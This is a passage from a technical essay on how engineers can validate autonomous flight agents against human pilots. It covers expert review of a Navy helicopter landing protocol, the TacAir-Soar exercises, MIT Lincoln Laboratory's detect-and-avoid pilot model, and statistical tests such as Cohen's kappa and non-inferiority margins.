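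Trained observers can supply some of the missing context. They notice actions that a pilot would not think to report, such as handing a checklist to a relief pilot because a colleague is busy on the radio. *How Do Different Knowledge Frameworks Help Us Learn from Aviation Line Observations?* (Mumaw, Billman and Holbrook, 2021), a companion to Holbrook's paper, explains why such actions are difficult to record consistently. A pilot may act to prevent a problem that never appears, so the observer has to infer the intention. LOSA observers also organise their notes around threats and errors, which makes it easy to overlook a pilot who stopped a threat from developing. Crews may also fly more carefully when someone is watching.

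Observations can still change how an engineer sees a rule that would look obviously right from landing accidents alone. Pilots are normally supposed to go around if an approach is unstabilised, meaning that the speed, descent or position is outside set limits close to the ground. In the LOSA data, 87% of unstabilised approaches ended in a safe landing within all limits, and another 10% landed safely but exceeded some limit, for example by landing slightly long. Crews went around on the remaining 3%, and 98% of those go-arounds exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

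These figures show that an agent that always obeyed the rule would go around about 33 times as often as these crews did. Testers would have to examine its go-arounds as carefully as its landings, which they might not think to do if they had read only about landing accidents. The figures do not show that landing is safer, because even a very small share of crashes could justify the rule.

### Learning from normal operations

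Aviation organisations have begun to collect this kind of evidence deliberately. BALPA is taking part in a Flight Safety Foundation initiative called Learning from All Operations, and plans to ask its members how they worked together to deal with technical faults, bad weather and other problems. Their accounts could reveal skills that nobody has written down, though pilots will probably remember dramatic saves better than routine ones. *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System* (Prinzel, Krois and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety systems should combine several sources of data, including data on what people do to keep flights safe, and analyse them soon enough to act on emerging risks.

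In his 2025 webinar, Barshi argued that designers who want to replace people often lack data on what those people contribute, and so don't build those contributions into the system. He called for data on how people produce safety as well as on how they fail. Holbrook and Null, in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (2023), call one obstacle to collecting such data the "paradox of prevention". When a pilot prevents a problem, the flight looks the same afterwards as one that was never going to have a problem.

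Engineers would need to combine the sources to separate the two kinds of flight. Flight data could show that a pilot slowed down early, and the pilot or an observer could explain that the pilot did so to keep clear of a slower aircraft ahead. Engineers could then simulate the flight without the change in speed to see whether the two aircraft would have come too close. If so, they could place the agent in the same position and check whether it slows down in time.

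## What can expert pilots establish by reviewing the rules?

Much of what pilots do to keep a flight safe never appears in a report or on a flight recorder, so engineers also need to ask pilots directly. Before engineers write the rules, pilots can describe what they do, and afterwards they can check the rules for mistakes. Military modellers call an expert check of a finished model "face validation". The Dupuy Institute's *Face Validation* (2019) quotes a US Army pamphlet that defines it as experts comparing a model's structure and output with "their estimation of the real world". The experts are therefore comparing the model with their own beliefs, which may be wrong.

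*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (Costello and Xu, 2021) used experts in both ways. Costello and Xu wanted to produce evidence that could help the US Navy clear an agent to choose where to land a large helicopter in an unprepared zone, such as a field beside a road or a gap between buildings. They chose this task because it depends on a pilot's judgement, whereas most earlier work on certifying autonomy had dealt with clear-cut rules such as minimum distances between aircraft.

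### How the Navy decides to trust a pilot

The Navy leaves this landing decision to a helicopter aircraft commander, the qualified pilot responsible for the aircraft. Costello's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, describes how a pilot qualifies for that role. After initial helicopter training, the pilot joins a squadron for about three years, qualifies as a second pilot and completes a syllabus of training flights. Seventeen of the training events, totaling 36 flight hours, teach landing in unprepared zones. The pilot also needs at least 500 flight hours, including 150 in helicopters.

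The candidate then faces an oral board, where a panel of officers, most of them much more senior, asks questions for about two hours. Costello sat in on three of these boards. A junior member of the panel tests the candidate's memory of facts such as oil pressure limits, and the others describe difficult situations and ask what the candidate would do. One commanding officer likes to ask about a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery, which has no right answer.

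The board only makes a recommendation. The commanding officer decides based on whether he or she trusts the candidate's judgement when things go wrong. Costello calls this "a trust process" and contrasts it with aircraft approval, in which specialists review engineering evidence on each part.

An agent could answer the memory questions perfectly, but it's less clear what would earn it a commanding officer's trust. When Costello discussed the idea with the leaders of two squadrons, they agreed that such aircraft were the future but were glad they would not have to certify one. They thought a program could perform simple tasks but doubted it could act as a fully qualified commander in unplanned situations.

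### From a checklist to a decision protocol

Over several sessions, Costello and Xu interviewed senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders. They also followed junior pilots through the qualification process. They built their requirements around SWEEP, the Navy's checklist for landing in an unprepared zone. The letters stand for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power.

| Item | What the pilot judges | Limit in the protocol |
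|---|---|---|
| Size | Whether the helicopter fits, and whether anything on the ground is a threat | A circle 75 feet across, with no obstruction that would hinder a safe landing |
| Slope | Whether the helicopter might roll over as it touches down | 5 degrees front to back, 2 degrees side to side |
| Wind | Whether the wind is within limits, including near the ground, where it can shift | Headwind of 2 to 20 knots, crosswind below 5 knots |
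| Elevation | Whether the engines will perform well enough at that altitude | Below 3,000 feet above sea level |
| Escape route | Whether there is a way out if the landing goes wrong | A valid route back to the starting point |
| Power | Whether the engines have power to spare | A 10% margin until touchdown |

They then wrote a specification in the form of a state machine, which lists the stages of a task and the events that move the agent from one stage to another:

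1. The agent checks its fuel. If it has too little, it returns to base.
2. It selects a landing zone and goes through the SWEEP checks.
3. It plans a route to a point where it can hover over the zone.
4. It flies to that point and keeps checking that the zone still passes.
5. It descends and continues checking until it is on the ground.

If the zone fails or no route exists, the agent starts again. If a check fails during the approach, it flies the escape route back to the starting point before starting again. It can land anywhere as long as every check passes, so the limits form a clearance envelope.

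Costello and Xu examined the specification in PVS, a theorem prover that NASA also uses. They broke a successful landing down into ten basic statements, such as "the slope of the landing zone is adequate", and wrote them as logical conditions. One of the properties they stated in PVS was, in words:

```
(elevation out of limits OR wind out of limits)
    ⇒ landing zone not valid
```

Costello and Xu also ran the model on 11 imaginary landing zones. It accepted only the zone that satisfied all ten statements. Each of the others failed exactly one. The decision protocol, a flowchart for programmers to follow, combines the statements about the zone and the routes into eight yes-or-no assessments. The agent may attempt a landing in only one of the 256 possible combinations of results. They admit that the table of outcomes may look trivial, but say a certification official would use it as evidence.

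The table does show that the agent cannot trade one check against another, for example by accepting a steep slope because the wind is light. This is a verification result, and it doesn't show that 5 degrees is the right limit or that eight assessments are enough. Costello and Xu state that they have not formally verified the software or even the specification, because that would require validating all the assumptions underneath it.

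Those assumptions cover much of the pilot's skill. A pilot knows that the wind from the rotor will blow a tumbleweed out of the way, and that a tall bush under the helicopter could tip it over. The protocol includes only the question of whether an obstruction would hinder a safe landing, on the assumption that the agent can tell. Costello and Xu acknowledge that the task may look like a simple decision tree because the judgement calls are in the assumptions.

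### What four approvals out of four can show

Costello and Xu showed the protocol to four naval commanders, all with the authority to decide when a pilot qualifies. All four agreed that, if the assumptions were valid, the protocol was adequate for modelling how a fully qualified helicopter commander behaves in this task. However, the same officers had helped develop the requirements.

The four pilots' approval is useful because it suggests that Costello and Xu understood them correctly and lost nothing obvious when turning the interviews into logic. But the review is not an independent check, because the same pilots gave the interviews. If all four forgot a hazard then, they could easily forget it again during the review.

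Even four independent officers would be a small sample. Suppose that Costello and Xu had picked them at random from all the officers with this authority, and that a proportion *p* of those officers would approve the protocol. The chance of four approvals would be *p* multiplied by itself four times. To find the lowest value of *p* that is reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

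```
p⁴ = 0.05
p  = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47
```

At a one-sided 95% confidence level, four approvals out of four cannot rule out that about half of such officers would reject the protocol. Showing with the same confidence that at least 90% would approve would require 29 approvals out of 29.

A larger panel would still measure only opinion, not how often the helicopter would land safely. The officers also approved the protocol on condition that the assumptions held, so an officer could agree while doubting that any existing sensor could tell a bush from a tumbleweed. Costello analysed flight tests of a related helicopter system and found that the condition mattered, because the system could land under controlled conditions but not in situations nobody had anticipated.

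A pilot who already knows what a rule is meant to do could easily miss a problem like the one in the protocol's wind limit. Costello and Xu give the example of an empty football field at sea level in calm wind, which they expect to pass easily. But the wind assessment requires a headwind of at least 2 knots, so an agent that followed it literally would reject the field in still air. This may be only a slip in the example. PVS could not have caught it, because the model contains a statement that the wind is within limits but not the limits themselves.

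### Why pilots can read an agent's rules

Reviewers can find such slips because the protocol describes the landing in a pilot's terms. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents have the same advantage, because a pilot would probably explain a go-around by saying what he thought was on the runway, what he was trying to do and what he decided to do instead. Australian defence researchers made use of this in the 1990s, when they built simulated fighter pilots as BDI agents to study air combat. They drew the agents' plans as diagrams so that air force pilots could follow the tactics and point out mistakes without learning to program.

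The American programme TacAir-Soar, which simulated military pilots, used Soar rules instead. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 1997 exercise for 48 hours without a break.

Nobody could predict the program's behaviour just by reading its thousands of rules, so its developers gave experts several ways to check it. *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, describes these methods. Hyperlinks connected the rules to military doctrine and interviews with experts, so reviewers could see where a rule came from. Reviewers could also inspect the program's decisions as it ran, and experts judged the resulting behaviour.

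After two events in 1998, the experts wanted to better understand what each decision was based on. The developers built a display, the Situational Awareness Panel, to show what a simulated pilot was aware of and what it decided. If a simulated pilot fired at a friendly aircraft, an expert could use the panel to tell whether the cause was a bad rule or a false belief that the aircraft was hostile.

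The first of the two events, RoadRunner 98, was a five-day training exercise in which TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 sorties alongside people in flight simulators. One pilot lost his flight leader in the confusion, mistakenly joined a TacAir-Soar aircraft, and flew with it for some distance before an exercise controller corrected him. Nielsen and colleagues present this as evidence that the program was hard to distinguish from a human. The evidence is weak because this happened once, to a confused pilot who was looking at an image of an aircraft rather than studying its decisions. Nielsen also worked for the company that was bringing the program into military use.

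The detailed graphics at the same laboratory showed jerky flight corrections that more casual observers would have missed, so the pilots' ability to find faults depended partly on what they could see.

At the second event, a demonstration called COYOTE 98, a human pilot led a TacAir-Soar wingman by voice. His wording was imprecise, and the wingman moved out of sight. When he told it to turn to a heading of 270 degrees, it asked him to authenticate himself and kept flying in the same direction, because its procedures required it to verify unknown orders with a code. An expert who read that rule on paper would probably have approved it, but its effect on a leader who had merely used the wrong words became obvious only when the program ran.

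### How reliable are expert judgements?

Experts often supply the rules that they later review. A US National Academies report on modelling human behaviour cites the Soar work as a project in which military experts have to supply information about procedures and decision rules. This is unavoidable because programmers rarely know when a patrol pilot should engage an approaching enemy. But an expert's blind spots can then affect both the rules and the review.

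An experiment with infantry officers gives some idea of how reliable such reviews are. In *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models* (Goerger, McGinnis and Darken, 2004), 182 officers with experience of urban warfare watched computer-controlled soldiers attack and defend a simulated village, and answered up to 159 questions about how well the soldiers performed. Some officers believed they were watching a record of real soldiers, and others believed it was a simulation.

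The researchers looked for patterns in the officers' answers that suggested bias. Of the officers, 16% showed anchoring, meaning they stuck to their first impression after seeing evidence against it. Thirty percent showed what the researchers called confirmation bias, meaning their overall verdicts did not follow from their own detailed scores. At least one of four biases appeared in 53% of the officers. The officers' answers were inconsistent with one another on about 31% of the items, although they had all watched the same events.

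The 53% includes some officers whose behaviour may have been reasonable. The researchers counted an officer as biased if he gave no definite answer to at least a fifth of the questions, and 23 officers met this criterion. One of them answered only 16 of the 159 questions because he felt the simulation did not give him enough information, which is a legitimate complaint about a display. Excluding all 23 leaves at least 74 of the 182 officers, or 41%, who showed one of the other patterns.

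The answer scale also made a large difference. On the first overall question, about individual soldiers' skills, officers limited to pass or fail gave average scores of 0.82 and 0.92 out of 1, depending on what they believed they were watching. Officers with five-point or seven-point scales gave averages between 0.48 and 0.67. An officer with reservations can express them on a longer scale, but on a pass-or-fail question must either ignore them or fail the model. Still, pass-or-fail answers were more consistent and more accurate for whole tasks and scenarios, while the seven-point scale worked better for small subtasks. A panel reviewing an agent might therefore use a longer scale for individual decisions and pass or fail for the whole flight.

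The experts were infantry officers judging soldiers, so the percentages may not apply to pilots. Bias can also count against the software. When Goerger and colleagues removed the officers who showed bias, the average score on the same question rose from 0.68 to 0.80.

### What experts leave out

Even an unbiased expert may rely on knowledge he can't put into words, which researchers call tacit knowledge. A helicopter pilot may glance at a field and dislike it before he can say why, perhaps because the grass is moving differently at one end. If an interviewer asks for his rules, he will probably recite the SWEEP checklist the Navy taught him. An agent built from that answer will follow the checklist but lack whatever made the pilot dislike the field. When the pilot later reviews the agent's rules, he will recognise the checklist and may still not notice what is missing.

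Experts also disagree, and a finished rule can hide their disagreement. Suppose a dog runs onto the edge of a landing zone, and six out of ten pilots would leave at once while four would hover until it goes. If an engineer writes a rule to leave and doesn't record that four pilots would wait, a later reviewer will think an agent that waits is wrong.

Agreement among experts can also be misleading if they all trained in the same place. Costello and Xu mention that West Coast Navy helicopter pilots normally train in the desert near San Diego, where tall bushes are the main hazard to consider when defining a landing zone. In a town, fences and buildings matter more. A panel from one squadron might agree about bushes but give too little thought to fences.

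The interviewer can make these problems worse by asking leading questions such as "Does this protocol cover what you would check?", which encourages a yes, particularly from someone who helped to write the protocol. Costello was also a Navy commander asking fellow commanders about their joint work, which made disagreement harder, though it gives no reason to doubt their sincerity. It would be more useful to ask the pilots to describe a landing zone that the protocol would accept and they would refuse.

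A related risk of readable rules is that people tend to stop checking once an explanation sounds right. An agent that gives low fuel as its reason for diverting to the nearest airfield will seem competent, even if that airfield has a short runway or a thunderstorm overhead.

### Asking about real events

Interviewers can reach tacit knowledge by asking pilots what they did on a particular day instead of what they would do in general. For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large uncrewed aircraft. Each described one incident in which the pilot had intervened in automated flight and another in which the system had started the intervention. The incidents included bad weather, engine failure and a lost communications link.

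The interviewer then asked prepared questions about what the pilot already knew, what the surroundings were like, what the pilot did and how far the pilot trusted the system. Discussing each incident took about 40 minutes. In this method, called structured elicitation, every expert answers the same planned questions, so the result depends less on the interviewer's interests. The pilots referred most often to what their displays showed. This matters for writing an agent's rules because a remote pilot's decisions may depend heavily on the layout of a screen that the agent will never use.

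The method also partly fills the gap left by accident reports, because Grindley and colleagues asked pilots about events that did not end badly. But the accounts depend on the pilots' memories, and nine pilots are too few to represent the profession.

### Testing the reviewers and hiding the agent

A stronger review would have one group of experts help write the rules and another, from different squadrons or airlines, look for faults without knowing the first group's reasons. Each reviewer should write down a judgement before any discussion, because reviewers can quickly adopt a senior officer's opinion. Goerger and colleagues recommend training reviewers with examples of poor, fair and excellent performance, and describing exactly what each point on the rating scale means. They also suggest software that warns reviewers when their overall verdict does not match their detailed scores.

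Engineers can also test the reviewers by planting faults in a copy of the rules, as Webster and colleagues planted one to test their model checker. Suppose the reviewers find six of ten planted faults and three real faults that nobody knew about. If real faults are as easy to spot as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 60% of them, which suggests that there are five in total and two are still hidden. This estimate is more informative than the reviewers' approval alone, but it is rough, and real faults may well be harder to find.

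Blind comparison reduces the effect of reviewers' opinions about software. Pilots and the agent face the same simulated situations, and the engineers present all the decisions in the same format without revealing who made them. The reviewers then rate how acceptable each decision was. They should not be asked to guess which decisions came from the agent, since they might recognise it by an irrelevant trait, such as the jerky corrections in TacAir-Soar, or because it made an excellent decision faster than any human could. Hiding the source also means that the human decisions get the same scrutiny. If reviewers reject 8% of the agent's decisions, the engineers need the rejection rate for the pilots' decisions to interpret that figure.

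### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers can agree often without sharing much judgement. If both approve nearly everything, they will usually agree even if each one picks the occasional decision to reject at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ:

```
κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two pilots each review the same 100 decisions by the agent:

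| | Pilot B accepts | Pilot B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot A accepts | 85 | 5 |
| Pilot A rejects | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 decisions, so *P*ₒ is 0.90. Each pilot accepts 90% and rejects 10%. By chance, they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so *P*ₑ is 0.82.

```
κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44
```

Grindley and colleagues cite the usual convention that a value between 0.40 and 0.60 is moderate agreement and anything above 0.60 is substantial. The 90% therefore overstates the pilots' agreement. Of the 15 decisions that at least one pilot rejected, both rejected only 5. An engineer should ask the pilots about the other 10 before changing any rules, since one may have seen a danger that the other missed.

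Grindley and colleagues had a second researcher classify about 10% of their interview material and obtained a kappa of 0.51. This measures how well the two researchers agreed on what the pilots meant, not whether the pilots agreed with one another. Even a high kappa between pilots would not prove them right, because they could share the same mistake.

Kappa is undefined when two reviewers accept every decision, because the agreement expected by chance is then 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Similarly, the four naval officers answered only a single question, so we can't tell from their answers whether they judged the protocol carefully or would have approved any that looked sensible. Costello and Xu could have tested this by also showing the officers versions with a dangerous slope limit or no escape route, and seeing whether they rejected them.

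## How closely does the agent match measured pilot behaviour?

Pilots who review an agent's rules give opinions about good flying, but they don't always fly the way they say they do. Engineers can use a human-in-the-loop experiment to measure what pilots do. This is a simulation in which people make the decisions and a computer records their responses. Engineers can then put the agent in the same situations and compare its responses with the pilots'.

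At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Guendel, Kuffner and Maki recorded how pilots avoid other aircraft using only a display, and wrote software that imitates the pilots (*A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions*, 2017).

American standards writers needed to know whether a remote pilot could fly safely among other traffic using a detect-and-avoid system, which replaces the view from a cockpit with sensors, alerts and a display. A flight test might cover about a hundred encounters between aircraft, whereas a simulation can cover millions. Nobody can sit through that many, so the simulation needs a program that responds as a pilot would. *Proposal for a Sample Pilot Response Model*, a briefing in NASA's technical archive, gives the same reason for wanting one. The program was not intended to replace a pilot.

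A program that models pilots for a safety study has to reproduce slow reactions and poor choices, because assuming ideal pilots would make the study too optimistic. Guendel and colleagues ruled out the approach behind ALPHA, a program that flies simulated air combat, because there was no evidence that its decisions resembled a person's. A surrogate pilot does not need to copy human mistakes, but its designers can compare its behaviour with the same measurements of human pilots.

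### The three experiments

The pilots had to stay "well clear" of one other aircraft, the intruder, without straying far from their course. The pilot of an uncrewed aircraft loses well clear when three things are true at once: a measure of the time to closest approach is 35 seconds or less, the predicted horizontal miss distance is 4,000 feet or less, and the vertical separation is 450 feet or less.

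The display alerted the pilot as a conflict developed. A corrective alert meant there was time to ask air traffic control for permission to manoeuvre, and a warning alert meant the pilot should manoeuvre at once. Coloured bands showed which headings and altitudes would lead to a conflict. The pilot still had to decide when to manoeuvre, in which direction and how far.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
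|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2015 | May 2016 | May–June 2016 |
| Participants | 26 pilots of uncrewed aircraft | 27 pilots of uncrewed aircraft | 50 pilots of crewed aircraft |
| Median flying experience | 800 hours | 500 hours | 350 hours |
| Encounters per pilot | 23 | 18 | 50 |
| Length of an encounter | 4–6 minutes | 3–4 minutes | About 1 minute |
| Avoidance manoeuvres recorded | 800 | 703 | 3,299 |

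In the first experiment, almost all the intruders flew in a straight line. The pilots had to wait for an alert in one set of encounters and could manoeuvre at any time in the other. In the second experiment, 11 of the 18 intruders manoeuvred, and the pilots also had to answer messages about matters such as their fuel level. Eight of these pilots had taken part in the first experiment. The third experiment used many short encounters to test when pilots revise a manoeuvre they have already begun. In half of them, the display showed the intruder's position with small errors.

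The pilots' responses varied widely. In the first encounter of Experiment 2, every pilot stayed well clear, but some moved earlier than others, and they went in different directions. Pilots also reacted more slowly when the intruder was climbing or descending than when it was level. In Experiment 1, the average reaction times were 8.62 and 4.35 seconds respectively, probably because a map seen from above shows a change of heading more clearly than a change of altitude. The gap was much smaller in Experiment 2, where the times were 4.5 and 3.63 seconds.

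The display seems to have affected the choice of manoeuvre too. Earlier studies had found that pilots in cockpits prefer to climb or descend. In Experiment 3, pilots of crewed aircraft used an overhead display, and in the 1,231 cases where the guidance suggested both kinds of manoeuvre, they turned 58.8% of the time, changed altitude 34.7% of the time and did both 6.5% of the time. But in Experiment 2, the preference for turning weakened or reversed when pilots flew a more agile simulated aircraft, similar to the one they flew at work. An engineer who compares an agent with pilots therefore has to give both the same aircraft and the same information, or the results will partly reflect differences in equipment.

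The first experiment also shows why measurements can add to what pilots say. The pilots ranked the coloured bands near the bottom when asked what had influenced their choices. Yet a simple rule, that they would turn whichever way the bands made easier, predicted their direction about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for a rule based on right of way. Guendel and colleagues were not certain whether the pilots had relied on the bands without realising it or the software's calculation had resembled their own reasoning.

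### Turning measurements into a model

The Lincoln model checks the situation once a second and makes a pilot's three choices separately, starting with when to move. It draws each delay at random from a probability distribution that the researchers fitted to their data or to NASA's:

- Noticing the alert and forming a plan takes 5 seconds on average. The average in Experiment 2 was 3.9 seconds, but the researchers used a longer time because volunteers who expect a conflict may react faster than pilots at work.
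- Getting permission from a controller takes 11 seconds on average, based on NASA recordings of pilots talking to someone playing that role. The model skips this step if there is a warning alert.
- Entering the command takes 3 seconds on average.

The total delay averages 19 seconds after a corrective alert and 8 seconds after a warning, but individual delays can be much longer. The first delay follows an exponential distribution, so short delays are common and longer ones are increasingly rare. With a mean of 5 seconds, about one delay in seven lasts more than 10 seconds.

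The model chooses a direction using rules, each with a weight that gives the chance of following it. In one of the researchers' examples, an intruder is descending towards the aircraft from above. The guidance shows that the pilot could avoid it by turning at least 13 degrees right, turning at least 28 degrees left, or descending 1,000 feet, but not by climbing.

The model first compares left with right. Both turns would resolve the alert, so it picks the smaller one with a probability of 80%. (If the two differed by more than 40 degrees, it would always pick the smaller.) It then compares climbing with descending and always picks descending, because that leads to a lower alert level. Finally, it chooses between the turn and the descent. For an aircraft that turns quickly but climbs and descends slowly, it turns 65% of the time. The chances are therefore:

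```
Turn right:  0.65 × 0.80  =  52%
Turn left:   0.65 × 0.20  =  13%
Descend:     0.35 × 1.00  =  35%
Climb:                        0%
```

The last choice is how large a manoeuvre to make. Pilots usually added a margin to the smallest manoeuvre that the guidance suggested. The margin averaged about 30 degrees when they had chosen the smaller turn, 15 degrees for the larger turn, and 500 feet for a change of altitude. In this example, the average turn would be about 43 degrees in either direction.

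These weighted rules have a different purpose from an agent's decision rules. They describe what a group of pilots chose but not why, so an agent that followed them would make the larger turn one time in five for no reason. The model also handles only one intruder and never combines a turn with a climb, which pilots did in 5% to 20% of their manoeuvres. It has no rule for when to return to course, and in NASA's experiments, returning too early was one cause of lost separation.

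### Did the model behave like the pilots?

To validate the model, the researchers ran it 1,000 times through each of the 18 encounters in Experiment 2. Scaled to the number of flights the pilots made, its results included 34.24 losses of well clear, compared with 38 for the pilots. They also included 0.14 near mid-air collisions (aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically), while the pilots had none.

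Most of the model's numbers came from Experiment 2, and so did the encounters and pilots in the test, so the model was not tested on unseen data. Guendel and colleagues explain that they needed all the data they could collect to build the model. They had fitted delays, directions and sizes but not losses of well clear, so checking those losses gave the test some independence. The result shows that the model's separate parts together produce realistic outcomes, but not that the model would predict how new pilots behave, or how the same pilots would behave in new encounters. To test that, the researchers could have fitted the model to 20 of the pilots in 12 of the encounters, and then tried to predict how the other 7 pilots behaved in the other 6 encounters.

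The agreement also looks closer in the totals than in the individual encounters. In 15 of the 18 encounters, the model's rate of lost separation fell within the 95% confidence bounds for the pilots' rate, but those bounds are wide because each encounter had only 27 pilots. Even if none of the 27 lost well clear, the true rate could be as high as about 13%.

In encounter 16, the model did much worse than the pilots. The circling intruder set off two separate alerts, the first lasting about 10 seconds. If the model had not moved during the first alert, it could do nothing until the second, when it was almost too late. The pilots could still carry out a decision they had made during the first alert. The model acted in time in 340 of its 1,000 runs. It lost well clear in 17% of those runs and 80% of the rest, for a total of about 586 losses, almost half of its losses across all 18 encounters.

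In encounters 9 and 12, the model did better than the pilots, who started moving later. The model never waits for a controller's permission once a warning appears, but some of the pilots may have waited. The total of 34 is close to 38 partly because these errors offset each other. An engineer who compared only total outcomes could miss similar errors.

The researchers also note that remote pilots did not yet do this job with this equipment, so their habits may change once they do. To reduce this problem, the researchers spent about a third of each session on training, and they expected to have to re-examine the model periodically.

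They then demonstrated the pilot model in a simulation of a million encounters with perfect sensors. With the detect-and-avoid system and the simulated pilot, there were 3.9% as many near-collisions and 13.2% as many losses of well clear as when nobody took any action. The simulated pilot caused about 44% of the remaining near-collisions by manoeuvring. An engineer could run an agent through the same million encounters and compare its figures with these. However, this would compare the agent with a model of pilots, so the agent might look better than real pilots in situations like encounter 16, where the model performs worse than they do.

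### Comparing one agent with many pilots

The Lincoln data suggest five things that engineers could compare, and each of them can mislead when used alone.

| What to compare | How to measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | Turn, climb, descend or hold course | Different actions can be equally safe |
| Timing | Seconds from the alert to the command | A quick response may be a hasty one |
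| Size | Degrees or feet beyond the minimum needed | A large manoeuvre may avoid one aircraft and disturb others |
| Separation | Distance at the closest point | The intruder may have happened to turn away |
| Outcome | Whether the aircraft lost well clear or collided | Collisions are too rare to appear in most experiments |

For the first three, the target is a distribution, meaning the range of things pilots do and how often they do each, because there is no single correct answer. An agent that always waits exactly 5 seconds has the same average initial delay as the Lincoln model, but it never has the delays of 10 or 15 seconds that can put a pilot in trouble. Comparing only averages would hide this advantage.

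Engineers can judge an agent's choices against how much pilots disagree with one another. Suppose 30 pilots fly the same 50 encounters, and each pilot makes the same choice as most of the other 29 in between 62% and 88% of them. If the agent matches the majority in 75% of the encounters, it is within the pilots' range. If it matches in only 40%, it is less typical than any of them, and the engineer should examine the encounters where it differed. Those encounters need checking even at 75%, because they could include a choice that no pilot would make.

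The same pilot may also respond differently to the same encounter, turning left one time and right the next. Engineers can measure this by repeating some encounters later in the session, disguised with small changes such as a different starting heading. If pilots repeat their own choice only 80% of the time, it makes little sense to expect an agent to match a particular pilot more often than that.

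### Equivalence and non-inferiority

When comparing outcomes, the engineer usually wants to make a claim about rates, such as that the agent has unsafe outcomes no more often than pilots do. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an established one. They use two kinds of test, both of which depend on a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice.

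A non-inferiority test checks that the agent is not worse than the pilots by more than the margin, and sets no limit on how much better it can be. An equivalence test applies the margin in both directions, so an agent that is better than the pilots by more than the margin also fails.

In an invented trial, the agent has an unsafe outcome in 4% of its flights and the pilots in 5% of theirs. The engineers have set the margin at 2 percentage points. If *n* is the number of independent flights in each group, the calculation is:

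```
Difference      =  4% − 5%  =  −1 point
Standard error  =  √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ n  +  0.05 × 0.95 ÷ n)
90% interval    =  difference ± 1.645 × standard error
```

The interval is the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the results. Its upper end must be below +2 points to show non-inferiority, and the whole interval must lie between −2 and +2 to show equivalence.

| Flights in each group | 90% interval, in points | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
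|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −4.4 to +2.4 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 2,000 | −2.08 to +0.08 | Shown | Narrowly not shown |

With 200 flights each, the agent could be 2.4 points worse than the pilots, which is more than the margin allows. With 2,000, it could be at most 0.08 points worse, so the engineers can claim non-inferiority. They still cannot claim equivalence, because the agent might be 2.08 points better. (The test uses a 90% interval because it allows a 5% chance of error at each end.)

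Non-inferiority is the right test for unsafe outcomes, because nobody would reject an agent for being slightly safer than pilots. Equivalence makes more sense for behaviour that other people have to predict, such as how soon an aircraft turns after a controller's instruction.

The choice of margin matters as much as the number of flights. If the pilots' rate of unsafe outcomes is 5%, a margin of two percentage points would allow the agent a rate of almost 7%, which is about 40% more unsafe outcomes. Engineers have to justify the margin by the harm it permits and set it before they see the results, as with the tolerance for behavioural equivalence. A two-point margin would also be useless for fatal accidents, which are so rare that they need other kinds of evidence.

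The calculation assumes that the flights are independent. If 10 pilots each fly 200 times, the result depends heavily on those 10 people, and the true interval is wider than the formula gives. An agent that always responds in the same way would produce the same result in all 2,000 runs of one scenario. The engineers need many different scenarios, drawn from the same source for the agent and the pilots.

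The same test can be applied roughly to the Lincoln model. The pilots lost well clear in 38 of 486 flights, or 7.8%, and the model did so in 7.0% of its runs. The 90% interval for the difference (model minus pilots) runs from about −2.8 to +1.3 points. Because the model is supposed to imitate pilots, not outperform them, the test is for equivalence, which the model would meet with a margin of 3 points but not 2. The interval is probably too narrow, since it treats the 486 flights as independent when they came from only 27 people.

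### Why finding no difference is not enough

Researchers often use a different kind of test, in which they assume that two groups are the same and look for strong evidence that they differ. If the evidence is weak, they report "no significant difference". This doesn't prove that the groups are alike, because a small experiment will rarely find a difference even when a large one exists.

Suppose an agent flies 20 encounters and has three unsafe outcomes, while a group of pilots flies 20 in total and has one. The agent has three times as many unsafe outcomes, but Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.6, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant. If engineers treated this result as equivalence, they could make an agent more likely to pass by running fewer flights, because small trials are more likely to miss a real difference.

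In Experiment 3, Guendel and colleagues found no significant difference between pilots' responses with perfect position data and with slightly inaccurate data. They avoided the mistake of concluding that inaccurate data are harmless. The errors were small, some participants had not noticed them, and the researchers said further work was needed to find out how much error changes pilots' behaviour.

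A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. In Experiment 2, pilots responded 0.87 seconds more slowly to climbing or descending intruders than to level ones, a statistically significant difference. Whether that delay matters depends on how much time the pilot has left, which a significance test does not measure.

### Learned agents and language models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 compare newer kinds of software with pilots or with records of their flying. Most of this software has no explicit decision rules. Some programs learned by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning), and others are language models, which learn from large amounts of text.

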